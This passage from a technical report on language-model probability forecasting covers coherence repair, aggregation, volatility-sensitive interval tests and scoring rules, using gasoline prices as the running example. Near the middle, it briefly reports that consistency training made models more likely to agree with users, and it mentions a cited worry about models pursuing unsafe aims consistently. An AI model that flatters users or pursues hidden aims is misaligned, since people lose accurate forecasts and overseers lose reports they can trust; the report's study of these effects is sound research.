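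Least squares takes as many percentage points from a small bin as from a large one. If the lowest bin had been 1%, the repair would have set it to zero, a bad result for anyone who cares about extreme prices. Dividing every bin by the total avoids this. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* uses division to correct a model's confidence in a claim. The model writes several rival claims and states its confidence in each independently, and the method divides the original confidence by the total.

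Which method works better depends on what caused the error. Suppose the model's real probabilities are the original five, but it pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 50%. When asked about one bin per session, it states 14%, 23%, 32%, 27.5% and 18.5%, which total 115%. Least squares subtracts 3 points from each answer, leaving errors of at most 1 point. Dividing each answer by the total leaves errors of up to 2.2 points. If the errors had been proportional to the probabilities, division would have recovered the probabilities exactly.

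When many answers are linked, software can satisfy one group of constraints at a time and repeat until all of them hold. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) uses one such method, Boyle–Dykstra projection, for systems in which several components each answer part of a question. The probabilities these systems gave to mutually exclusive outcomes could total more than 200%. Three other remedies each failed or made the inconsistency worse in some cases: giving the components retrieved documents, telling them the full list of outcomes, and asking another language model to reconcile the answers. The projection removed the inconsistency every time, because it is designed to guarantee this.

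### Sorting quantiles

Sorting is enough to repair quantiles that are out of order. If a model gives a 25% quantile of $3.95 and a median of $3.92, swapping them produces a valid CDF. The swap also lowers the pinball loss, the penalty for quantile forecasts, whatever the price turns out to be. For levels τ₁ < τ₂ with stated values a > b, the total loss falls by exactly (τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b), which here is 0.25 × 3 cents, or 0.75 cents. A least-squares repair would instead set both quantiles to $3.935, which puts a quarter of the probability on that single price.

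Sorting is only suitable for small errors. If the model gives the 25% quantile in cents, as 375, and the others in dollars, sorting makes $375 the 95% quantile. A program should check the units first and reject any answer that sorting would move far.

### What a repair guarantees

In 2009, Joel Predd and colleagues proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. No other set scores better than a coherent one in every case. The theorem holds for any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected score is best only when forecasters report the probabilities they actually believe.

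For squared error, the least-squares repair is such a set. The final result is a coherent set of probabilities, with 100% for the bin that contains the price and 0% for the others. The coherent sets form a convex shape, and moving from a point outside a convex shape to the nearest point in it shortens the distance to every point in the shape. The repair therefore reduces the total squared error by at least the sum of the squared changes.

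In the gasoline example, the total for the six answers falls by 0.0016, a tiny improvement, whichever bin the price lands in. If the price is between $4.00 and $4.20, the total goes from 1.0166 to 1.0150.

Repairing inconsistent answers can make an individual answer worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a model that puts a 40% chance on a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance on a win by at least 5%. Least squares changes both to 45%. If the right probabilities are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was correct and moves to 45%, but the total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025 because the second answer improves by more.

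The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the repaired forecast is close to the truth. If the evidence supports only a 20% chance of gasoline above $4.00, the repaired 43.3% is still about 23 points too high, because a repair can't remove an error that all the answers share.

### How much accuracy repair adds in practice

Yuan and colleagues tested several repairs on 1,587 yes-or-no questions released between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about, for example, the opposite event, a full list of alternatives, or a chain of events in which each implied the next. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast every question separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts for a group of related questions, and the reasoning behind them, and issue new forecasts. The table shows the changes from the original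 forecasts, where negative numbers are better.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should total 100% | Order of nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Ten runs combined | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Projection took little compute and produced a small gain of 2.8%. The theorem did not guarantee this gain, because the researchers scored only the original questions and not the invented ones. The untrained language model also produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but they were less accurate than the originals. A user who asks a chatbot to "make these numbers consistent" may lose accuracy in the same way.

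The trained model's advantage came from the reasoning. Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for projection. This makes sense, because 40% and 46% don't show which is based on better evidence, while the reasoning might show that one session's forecast left out a refinery closure.

Correcting calibration can make repaired probabilities incoherent again. In one study, adjusting each probability separately with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to past results, increased violations of the totals by 28%. Forecasts should therefore get another coherence check after calibration.

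### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Two sessions can each produce a coherent distribution and still disagree. Suppose one gives a normal distribution centred on $3.80 and the other gives one centred on $4.20, both with a standard deviation of 10 cents. We can combine them by averaging the cumulative probabilities at each price, F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x), which gives a mixture of the two distributions. We can instead average the prices at each probability level, q(τ) = ½q₁(τ) + ½q₂(τ).

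| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Standard deviation | 22 cents | 10 cents |
| 5% and 95% quantiles | $3.67 and $4.33 | $3.84 and $4.16 |
| Chance of a price from $3.95 to $4.05 | 6% | 38% |
| Chance of a price above $4.25 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Expected payout of the $4.25 cap | $990 | $20 |

The variance of the mixture is the average variance of the forecasts plus the variance of their means. Here that is 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22. Averaging quantiles leaves out the second term and produces another normal distribution, with its peak at a price that is unlikely under both sessions' forecasts.

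Averaging probabilities is appropriate when the sessions describe different scenarios. If one assumes that a pipeline reopens and the other that it stays shut, the price will probably be near $3.80 or near $4.20, and the mixture has a peak at each. The expected payout under the mixture is the average of the expected payouts under the two forecasts. If the sessions are instead noisy estimates of one distribution, averaging quantiles is appropriate. For example, if the centre moves because only one prompt mentions a coffee, the disagreement comes from the prompts rather than the oil market, so it shouldn't widen the forecast.

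Averaging probabilities makes the result too wide when each forecast is already calibrated, because it adds the disagreement between forecasts to spreads that already allow for it, but the extra width helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Averaging probabilities is therefore the safer choice for a model with no track record, since a forecast that is too narrow would understate the risk the firm wants to insure against. The choice hardly matters when sessions nearly agree. With centres of $3.98 and $4.02, averaging probabilities gives a standard deviation of 10.2 cents, and the other method gives 10 cents.

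Metaculus averages probabilities when it combines numerical forecasts, but takes the median for yes-or-no questions. Averaging coherent forecasts always gives a coherent forecast. A single extreme answer has little effect on a median, but the medians of several bins may not add up to 100%. If three sessions give 60/20/20, 20/60/20 and 20/20/60 for three bins, every median is 20% and the total is 60%. Metaculus therefore rescales the medians on multiple-choice questions.

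### Repeating the question and adding other models

Averaging repeated answers can remove only the inconsistency that varies between sessions. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from GPT-OSS-120B to each question about next-day stock returns before computing the arbitrage profit. Averaging can never produce a higher profit than the mean of the separate profits, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. The profit fell only modestly, since averaging can't change the 95% of answers that were identical in every repeat.

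Combining ten runs helped much more in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, probably because GPT-5.1 could find different news in each run. But more than half of the violations of the totals remained. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether a direct probability agrees with one built from separate cases, also finds inconsistencies that persist when the wording changes. These inconsistencies mostly differ from item to item, so no fixed correction removes them.

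Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. Going from 4 answers to 16 reduced the calibration error by 22% across six models, but the gap in confidence between two wordings of the same question grew by 16%, because the extra answers measured an existing inconsistency more precisely.

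Combining different models is a better way to get different errors. Metaculus compared teams of bots with a team of professional forecasters on 99 questions, using a score where zero means equal accuracy. The best single bot scored −4.5, and teams of the best 2 to 10 bots scored around −2. Scores got worse as weaker bots were added beyond ten, then levelled off at about 50 bots. The differences between the small teams were within the noise, and only 21 of the questions had continuous answers, so the result supports combining a few good models but not a specific number of them.

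### Training models to be coherent

Repairs have to be repeated for each new set of answers, but training could make a model's answers coherent from the start. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit, which is the profit a bettor could be sure of making from the model's answers, as a penalty in training. A program would invent events with known logical relationships and ask the model for their probabilities in several wordings. A second model could look for questions that produce large penalties. The penalty can be calculated without knowing how any event turned out, so the supply of training questions is almost unlimited.

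Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, trained a model by penalising the profits a bettor could make from four kinds of inconsistency. Its answers were more coherent than those of a model trained on the Brier score, both on questions like those in training and on different ones. This is to be expected, because the model was trained for coherence, and it doesn't establish that its probabilities were more accurate.

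A model could avoid the penalty by giving the same distribution for every outcome. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) warn of such degenerate solutions in *Position* and argue that consistency training needs an ordinary training objective alongside it. One way to combine the two is to maximise L + w·C, where L measures performance on the ordinary task, C measures consistency and w sets their relative weight. Another is to allow only models that satisfy the consistency constraints. A third is to pull the model towards the nearest distribution that satisfies them, which resembles repairing its answers during training. Yuan and colleagues train their model the first way, with roughly equal weights on accuracy, consistency and closeness to the original forecasts.

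### Whether repair hides a warning sign

Inconsistent answers are evidence that a forecast is unreliable. For every model in *Latent Coherence*, answers with large inconsistencies had two to five times the error of coherent ones. A repaired forecast looks as coherent as one that needed no repair, so a manager who sees only the repaired gasoline distribution will probably trust it too much.

With repair, the remedy is to save the original answers and report how far the repair moved them. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* uses this distance as a check while a system is running. The firm could automatically repair a gap of a few points, but ask the model again or consult a person if the gap is unusually large for that model or would change the decision about the cap.

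The objection is stronger against training, which leaves no original answers to save. A model trained to give the same forecast with and without the remark "my gut says around 70%" could learn to do so by moving both forecasts towards 70%. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with the user. They also consider that a model might become consistent in pursuing unsafe aims, and reply that deception is harder to sustain when the constraints cover many situations. That reply doesn't apply well to forecasts, because a model can give a wrong distribution that satisfies every law of probability without trying to deceive.

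Keeping some consistency checks out of training helps only partly, because a model that passes them may have learned to reason better about related events or may just have become consistent about its mistakes. Only scoring its forecasts against outcomes can distinguish the two. Training on outcomes may also make a model more coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its inconsistencies, although the training did not target them.

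## Testing whether the spread follows the volatility of the evidence

Suppose one prompt shows a model 20 past monthly changes in the gasoline price with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and another shows 20 changes with a standard deviation of 20 cents. If the model states the same 90% interval for the next change both times, at least one interval is wrong, even if each comes from a coherent distribution. A formula gives the correct width for simple series, so a researcher can run this test without waiting for any outcome.

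### The correct width

Take n independent draws from one normal distribution, and a forecaster who knows nothing about its mean and variance except what the draws show. The correct 90% interval for the next draw is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where m is the average of the observations, s is their standard deviation, and t is the 95% quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the noise in the next observation and the 1/n for uncertainty about the mean. The value of t is above the normal distribution's 1.645 because s is only an estimate. With 20 observations t is 1.729, so the interval extends 1.77 standard deviations to either side. That is about 18 cents for the first gasoline series and 35 cents for the second, so doubling the volatility doubles the width.

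More data narrows the interval for the long-run average towards zero, but not the interval for a single outcome.

| Observations | Half-width of the 90% interval for the next observation | Half-width for the long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 s | 0.95 s |
| 20 | 1.77 s | 0.39 s |
| 100 | 1.67 s | 0.17 s |
| Unlimited | 1.64 s | 0 |

The spread should also grow with the forecast horizon. If monthly changes are independent, the price follows a random walk, and the standard deviation of its total change over h months is σ√h, so a forecast four months ahead should be twice as wide as one for next month. Forecasts should widen more slowly for series that tend to return to a normal level. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) adjusts the intervals of dedicated time-series models to local volatility. For one of these models, Chronos, the intervals for bike rentals were only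 14% to 17% wider at 9 to 16 steps ahead than at 1 to 4.

When a prompt lists prices instead of monthly changes, a model may mistake the spread of the prices for the volatility. Over 20 months of a random walk, the standard deviation of the prices is typically about 1.9 times that of the monthly changes, so this mistake makes the interval for next month almost twice as wide as it should be.

### A slope test

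The researcher generates one series of random deviations, multiplies them by several factors and adds each set to the same average. The resulting series differ only in volatility. The average has to stay fixed, because a model that always answers "plus or minus 10% of the price" would pass a test in which everything doubled together. The researcher then fits the line

ln(stated width) = a + b · ln(correct width).

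If the slope b is 1, doubling the correct width doubles the stated width. If b is 0, the stated width doesn't change with volatility. A model with a slope of 1 can still be overconfident. For example, its intervals might always be 30% too narrow, but multiplying every width by the same factor would correct them. The rank correlation that Lei and Cooper used can't distinguish these cases.

Coverage can hide a bad slope. The following model has a slope of 0.5 and is right only at the middle volatility.

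| Standard deviation of past changes | Correct half-width | Stated half-width | Share of outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 9 cents | 13 cents | 98% |
| 10 cents | 18 cents | 18 cents | 90% |
| 20 cents | 35 cents | 25 cents | 76% |

The 90% intervals contain 88% of outcomes overall, but in volatile periods, when the delivery firm most needs its price cap, almost a quarter of outcomes fall outside them.

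The test uses 30 sets of deviations and four volatilities, each double the last, with 20 sessions for each combination, or 2,400 sessions in total. If the average log width for each combination scatters around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3, the slope has a standard error of about 0.035, which is precise enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.9.

### Changing volatility, heavy tails and conflicting reports

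The volatility of real series changes over time. Suppose the gasoline price changes by about 5 cents a month for 15 months and then by about 20 cents a month for five. If the prompt says that conditions changed permanently when the larger changes began, only the last five months are relevant, and the interval should be about ±47 cents. If the five volatile months come first and the prompt says that conditions changed permanently after them, only the 15 calm months are relevant, and the interval should be about ±9 cents. A model that ignores the order would answer about ±19 cents both times, so a researcher can check whether a model uses the order by rearranging the same 20 numbers.

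To simulate gradual changes, the researcher can use a GARCH model, a standard tool in finance, in which

next variance = ω + α · (latest change)² + β · (current variance).

With ω = 10, α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and a current standard deviation of 10 cents, a 30-cent change raises the next standard deviation to 16 cents, and a month without change lowers it to 9. If the prompt describes this process, the model has enough information to calculate the answer.

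Heavier tails widen some intervals and narrow others when the standard deviation stays the same. If a normal distribution is replaced by a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, the 99% interval grows from ±2.58 to ±3.37 standard deviations, but the 90% interval shrinks from ±1.64 to ±1.36 because more of the outcomes lie close to the centre. A test should ask for both intervals, to detect a model that responds to an outlier by wrongly widening both.

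When text reports conflict, the correct width of the forecast depends on how the reports were produced. If two analysts predict $3.80 and $4.20, and each makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the combined forecast is $4.00 with a standard deviation of 7 cents. The standard deviation would be the same if both had predicted $4.00. However, analysts this reliable would differ by 40 cents or more only about once in 200 cases, so the gap is evidence that they are less reliable than the prompt specifies. If one report is wrong and nobody knows which, the standard deviation is 22 cents, as with the earlier mixture of two sessions. The test therefore has a correct answer only if the prompt specifies how reliable the reports are and whether that reliability is certain.

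### GPT-4o and ten years of stock returns

The closest published work compares a model's intervals with the past returns in its prompt. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, drew 500 stock-months at random from 1926 to 2023. For each one, they gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns without naming the stock. They asked for next month's expected return, plus two estimates that form an 80% interval: one with a 1-in-10 chance of being too high and one with a 1-in-10 chance of being too low. The model gave a usable answer in 485 cases.

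| | GPT-4o | 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns |
|---|---|---|
| Average lower bound | −10.8% | −10.7% |
| Average upper bound | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Next return below the interval | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Next return inside | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Next return above | 19.3% | 10.6% |

The shortfall is entirely at the upper bound, which GPT-4o set too low. Individual stocks have more very large gains than equally large losses, but GPT-4o's intervals extend further below its expected return than above it. The expected return averaged 2.0%, which is 12.8 points above the average lower bound and only 8.3 points below the average upper bound. It was also too high, since past returns averaged 1.4%.

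Better instructions hardly helped. Coverage was between 69.8% and 71.9% when GPT-4o was told to think step by step, choose a suitable statistical model, avoid human biases or first imagine a histogram. Chen, Green and colleagues also asked it for probabilities in nine bins, from below −30% to 30% or more. A study they cite found that people give less optimistic forecasts in this format, but GPT-4o still assigned gains a higher probability than their past frequency.

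Another experiment gave the model a chart of the last 12 months. The model's forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher when the chart showed returns as bars than when it showed prices as a line, the opposite of what an earlier study found in people. Asking for a price or for a return made little difference. The experiment covered only single forecasts, so it doesn't show whether a chart changes the spread.

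Chen, Green and colleagues report how the stated width and past volatility vary across stocks, but they did not regress width on volatility. The historical width is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns, and the last column is the stated width divided by the historical width.

| Position among the stocks | Stated width, in points | Historical width, in points | Ratio |
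|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 11.0 | 11.7 | 0.94 |
| 25th percentile | 15.9 | 17.1 | 0.93 |
| Median | 19.4 | 22.5 | 0.86 |
| 75th percentile | 24.9 | 29.7 | 0.84 |
| 95th percentile | 35.4 | 47.7 | 0.74 |

A regression slope equals the correlation between the two variables times the ratio of their standard deviations. On a log scale, the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 1.17 for the stated widths and 1.41 for the historical ones, a ratio of 0.83. The slope is therefore at most about 0.83, and it would be about 0.5 if the correlation were 0.6. The widths probably do respond to volatility, because only the returns differed between the prompts. A slope slightly below 1 would be reasonable for these data, since an unusually wide historical range is partly due to chance and very volatile stocks tend to calm down.

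A further experiment suggests that GPT-4o can miss the structure of a series entirely. Chen, Green and colleagues simulated series of 12 monthly market returns with autocorrelations from −0.9 to 0.9 and asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise over the next six months. With an autocorrelation of −0.9, a good month usually precedes a bad one. But the latest return affected the answer in the same direction as with an autocorrelation of 0.9, and almost as strongly (5.9 compared with 6.6). Autocorrelation also changes the correct spread. If the autocorrelation is φ and the returns have a standard deviation of σ, the next return, given the latest one, has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − φ²), which is only 0.44σ when φ is 0.9 or −0.9. The experiment tested only direction, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o would have narrowed its interval.

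GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. The study included some later models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only for the question about the market's direction.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have changed only the volatility of a series and compared a current model's stated spread with the correct one. The evidence on newer models is indirect.

The broadest test is *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news. The models could search a collection of articles before answering. Every model gave wider intervals, relative to the true value, when its estimates were further off, though the strength of this relationship varied considerably between models.

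Two features of the design weaken this result. Dividing both the width and the error by the true value can by itself create a relationship between them. An interval from 100 to 300 has a relative width of 100% and no error if the truth is 200, but a relative width of 400% and an error of 300% if the truth is 50. The prompt also included an instruction to give wide intervals if the models found no relevant articles.

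On the same benchmark, coverage dropped from about 86% on questions where a model searched once to 65% where it searched five times. The models probably searched more on harder questions, which suggests that their intervals didn't widen enough to make up for the difficulty. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, each model widened its answers, but the gap between requested and actual coverage grew at higher levels. GPT-4o's intervals for stock returns also fell further short of the historical ones as the level rose.

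*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test, but it changes the mean instead of the volatility. A model read 1,000 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 300, followed by numbers from one with a mean of 700 and the same spread. The mean of the model's output distribution moved quickly to the new level, while the variance jumped at first and took longer to settle. Some extra variance is justified after such a change, because the first few new numbers could be outliers or the start of a new pattern.

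Whether the spread appears to respond can also depend on how it is measured. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed parts of the context that models needed to answer questions, and sampled their answers repeatedly. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they scatter over alternatives, rose steadily as more context was removed, but a confidence score computed from the same samples stayed high even as accuracy collapsed. A slope test on gasoline prices could likewise give different results for stated intervals and repeated answers, although missing context isn't the same as volatile data.

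Other studies have models forecast volatility itself. Asaad, Mohajer Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026), in *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning*, gave GPT-4o-mini recent daily returns and asked for the next day's squared return, which they used as a measure of variance. Forecasts from a plain prompt were reasonable in calm markets and much worse in turbulent ones. The researchers then added worked examples to the prompt, choosing more from calm or from turbulent periods depending on the average variance of the last few days. With these examples, the error on the S&P 500 stock index was about 27% lower than that of the best classical method tested.

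If returns are normal, the median squared return is only 45% of the variance. A model that minimises its average absolute error will tend to forecast that median, and an interval calculated from such a forecast would be about a third too narrow.

Telling a model that conditions have changed also seems to help. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) improved pretrained models' forecasts of market volatility around Federal Reserve announcements by giving them information about the change point, without retraining. That information can come from text. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026) added a language model's reading of documents to statistical methods for finding breaks in the US Treasury market, and one method's detection rate rose from 62% to 100% of 26 known shifts. A prompt about gasoline prices should therefore give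 the date of a refinery closure instead of leaving the model to infer it from the prices.

### Updating beliefs one observation at a time

A forecaster who doesn't know whether volatility has changed has to infer it from the data. Suppose monthly changes in the gasoline price have a standard deviation of 10 cents in a calm market and 40 cents in a turbulent one, the two states are equally likely, and the market stays in the same state from one month to the next. The forecast for the next change then has a standard deviation of 29 cents. If the price moves by 30 cents, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a turbulent market to 94%, and the standard deviation for the following month rises to 39 cents. If it moves by 5 cents, the probability falls to 22% and the standard deviation to 21 cents. A model that updates correctly will therefore change its spread by the right amount.

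Filbry and colleagues used hypotheses of this kind to test belief updating, separately from their coherence test. In one task, models had to identify one of eight invented types of protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the distribution of results for each type, so software could use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact posterior probabilities from the evidence. The other task was a game of 20 questions about animals. Its reference probabilities came from the model's own judgments about individual answers, so it tests consistency.

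Filbry and colleagues measured the distance from the exact probabilities p to the model's probabilities q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · ln(p/q), which penalises overconfidence more than caution. If the exact probabilities are 80% and 20%, model probabilities of 95% and 5% give a divergence of 0.14, while 65% and 35% give 0.05.

Without reasoning, all five models were far from the exact posterior after a few experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. After the last experiment, the probability each model gave the correct protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a program that updated its probabilities exactly and chose its own experiments.

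When the three models that supported reasoning used it, they came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of the protein task, regardless of the number of experiments. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. Gemma-4-31B matched the exact program in identifying proteins, and its updates in the animal game stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In the harder version of the protein task, which requires a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close only when it could run Python, as in the earlier example.

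This is good evidence that current models can work out the correct spread when the prompt defines the possible states of the market and the model can run code. It is weaker evidence about ordinary forecasts, because there the model has to estimate the distribution of price changes in a turbulent market itself, and exact arithmetic won't correct a bad estimate.

### Calculating the distribution outside the model

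A different approach takes the final calculation away from the model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, have a language model read each item of evidence separately and report what it implies about the outcome. Software then computes the forecast. For a number such as a price, the procedure is:

1. The software sets a normal prior, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, from past values if they are available. Otherwise the model supplies one from general knowledge.
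2. The model reads one report at a time and extracts a value μᵢ. It also classifies the report, for example by source quality and by whether it measures the outcome directly.
3. A fixed table turns those classifications into a standard deviation σᵢ.
4. The software keeps one report from each group with a common source and adds up the precisions, 1/σ². The total is the precision of the forecast, and the forecast's mean is the average of μ₀ and the μᵢ, weighted by precision.

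Anyone can then remove a report and see how far the forecast moves. For all five models tested, this procedure scored better on a version of the CRPS than having the same model read all the evidence at once. The score fell from 0.54 to 0.02 for GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 0.259 to 0.258 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only 52 of the 347 questions had numerical answers, and the benchmark mixes forecasts with research questions whose answers are already fixed, so these scores are weak evidence about volatile prices.

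The rules also limit how far the spread can follow volatility. Suppose past prices give a prior of $4.00 with a standard deviation of 20 cents, and two recent, reliable reports each get the smallest standard deviation the table allows, 3% of the value, or 12 cents. The forecast then has a standard deviation of 7.8 cents. If the history is twice as volatile and σ₀ is 40 cents, it rises only to 8.3 cents, a slope of about 0.09. This would be right if the reports measured the April price itself. If they give today's price, their standard deviations should grow with volatility and with the time left until April, but the table doesn't adjust for either.

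Conflict between reports does not affect the spread, so values of $3.80 and $4.20 produce the same spread as two values of $4.00. When the prior comes from past data, the software also discards any report more than four prior standard deviations from the prior mean, because such a value is usually a mistake in the units. After a calm period with a standard deviation of 5 cents, it would discard a correct report that a refinery closure will push the price to $4.25.

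*Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025), which forecasts cases of hand, foot and mouth disease, leaves more to the model. Software computes the median percentage change over the last eight weeks, keeps it between 5% and 50%, and gives it to the model, which then states a mean and an uncertainty score. If the data and the text disagree, the model has to follow the data unless the text is coherent and convincing. The 5% minimum would be a mistake for gasoline. At a price of $4.00, 5% is 20 cents, so typical weekly changes of 4 cents and 12 cents would both go into the prompt as 5%.

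### Checking the result on real prices

Simulated series have exact answers, but success on them may not carry over to real ones. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three forecasting methods on a benchmark with artificial text and on one with real news, and the ranking reversed. On the artificial benchmark, the best method had Gemini 2.0 Flash write code to revise a time-series model's forecasts, and the worst was the time-series model alone. On the real one, the time-series model alone beat both methods that used Gemini. These comparisons concern errors in single forecasts, but a slope measured on simulated gasoline prices also needs to be checked on real ones.

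The real prices should come from after the model's training data ends. A model that has memorized the price of gasoline in a past month can rightly give a narrow interval for it, however volatile the preceding prices were. In the same study, the errors of two language models rose by about 13% after their training data ended, while those of two time-series models rose by less than 2%.

Market prices allow a rough comparison for real data, where the correct width of a forecast is unknown. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) used prices on the prediction market Kalshi to recover traders' distributions for upcoming economic figures, and found that these distributions were wider after large surprises. A researcher could check whether a model's gasoline price forecasts also widen after a month when the price was far from the previous forecast.

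The delivery firm can already make a simpler check by calculating the standard deviation of recent price changes, putting it in the prompt, and comparing the model's interval with the one from the formula. A narrower interval may be right, for example in late April, when most of the month's prices are already known. But if the model's interval is half as wide as the formula's, its reasoning should include a specific fact that isn't in the price history.

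## Scoring distributions against outcomes and correcting their width

The US average price of regular gasoline in April 2026 was $4.103 a gallon, which is inside the model's 90% interval of $3.50 to $4.40 and just below its 75% quantile. The delivery firm's $4.25 cap would have paid nothing. The price falling inside the interval doesn't show that the forecast was good, because much narrower and much wider intervals would also have contained it.

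### Four ways to score a forecast

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and it doesn't measure how wide those intervals are. A forecaster can reach exactly 90% coverage by making nine out of every ten intervals absurdly wide and the other one far too narrow.

Piskorz and colleagues trained their probe with the quantile loss, or pinball loss, which scores each predicted quantile separately and is lowest on average when the prediction is correct. For the τ-quantile, the loss is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, multiplied by τ if the outcome is above the prediction and by 1 − τ if it is below.

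| Quantile | Stated price | Loss at $4.103 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.50 | 0.05 × 0.603 = 0.030 |
| 25% | $3.75 | 0.25 × 0.353 = 0.088 |
| 50% | $3.92 | 0.50 × 0.183 = 0.092 |
| 75% | $4.12 | 0.25 × 0.017 = 0.004 |
| 95% | $4.40 | 0.05 × 0.297 = 0.015 |
| Average | | 0.046 |

The interval score for an interval from L to U with a stated probability of 1 − α is the width, U − L, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. For a 90% interval, each cent by which the outcome misses adds 20 cents to the score, so narrow intervals score well only if they rarely miss. The outcome fell inside the gasoline forecast's interval, so the score is the width, $0.90. This equals 20 times the sum of the losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles, because the interval score is a rescaled sum of those two losses.

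The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Here F is the CDF, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the squared differences between the two over all possible prices, so it rewards putting probability close to the outcome. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

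The CRPS can only be approximated from a few quantiles. *SPECTRA* (2026), on energy forecasting, uses twice the average quantile loss, which is 9.2 cents here. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) weights each quantile by a factor that depends on the distance to its neighbours. For these five levels the weights are 0.1, 0.225, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.1, which gives 9.6 cents. The exact CRPS of the lognormal curve fitted to the quantiles is 11 cents. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same quantile levels and the same formula for both.

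The next table adds the narrow and wide forecasts from the beginning, both with a median of $4.00, and shows what would have happened at a price of $4.50.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score at $4.103 | $0.33 | $1.32 | $0.90 |
| CRPS at $4.103 | 6 cents | 10 cents | 11 cents |
| Interval score at $4.50 | $7.04 | $1.32 | $2.90 |
| CRPS at $4.50 | 44 cents | 31 cents | 42 cents |

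The narrow forecast scored best at the actual price but would have scored worst at $4.50, so only the average over many outcomes can show which spread is right. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that strictly proper scores such as the CRPS encourage honest forecasts. Suppose prices vary around a forecaster's median with a standard deviation of 20 cents. Reporting 20 cents gives the lowest expected CRPS, 11.3 cents, compared with 12.2 for reporting 10 and 13.1 for reporting 40.

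These differences are small, and the CRPS penalises the forecast that is too wide more than the one that is too narrow. A logarithmic score, which depends on the density at the outcome, penalises the narrow forecast more. In the same example, halving the spread worsens the score by 0.81 on average, and doubling it worsens the score by 0.32. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, so an overconfident bot loses more there than it would under the CRPS.

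### How many outcomes a calibration test needs

The April price counts as one hit, which favours calibration by only 9 to 8, because a hit has a probability of 90% if the intervals are calibrated and 80% if their real coverage is 80%. Twenty outcomes are also too few to distinguish the two reliably. Intervals with 80% coverage would contain at least 18 of the 20 outcomes 21% of the time, and intervals with 90% coverage would contain 16 or fewer 13% of the time.

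Suppose a tester accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a calibrated forecaster and wants an 80% chance of detecting one with 80% coverage. The required number of outcomes is about

n = [(1.96·√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84·√(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 85.

With one gasoline price a month, that takes seven years. Forecasting many prices at once is faster, but one oil shock can push all of them out of their intervals. If hits and misses for 50 state averages have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the 50 outcomes provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Metaculus gives some questions less weight for this reason.

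### Outcomes the model has already seen

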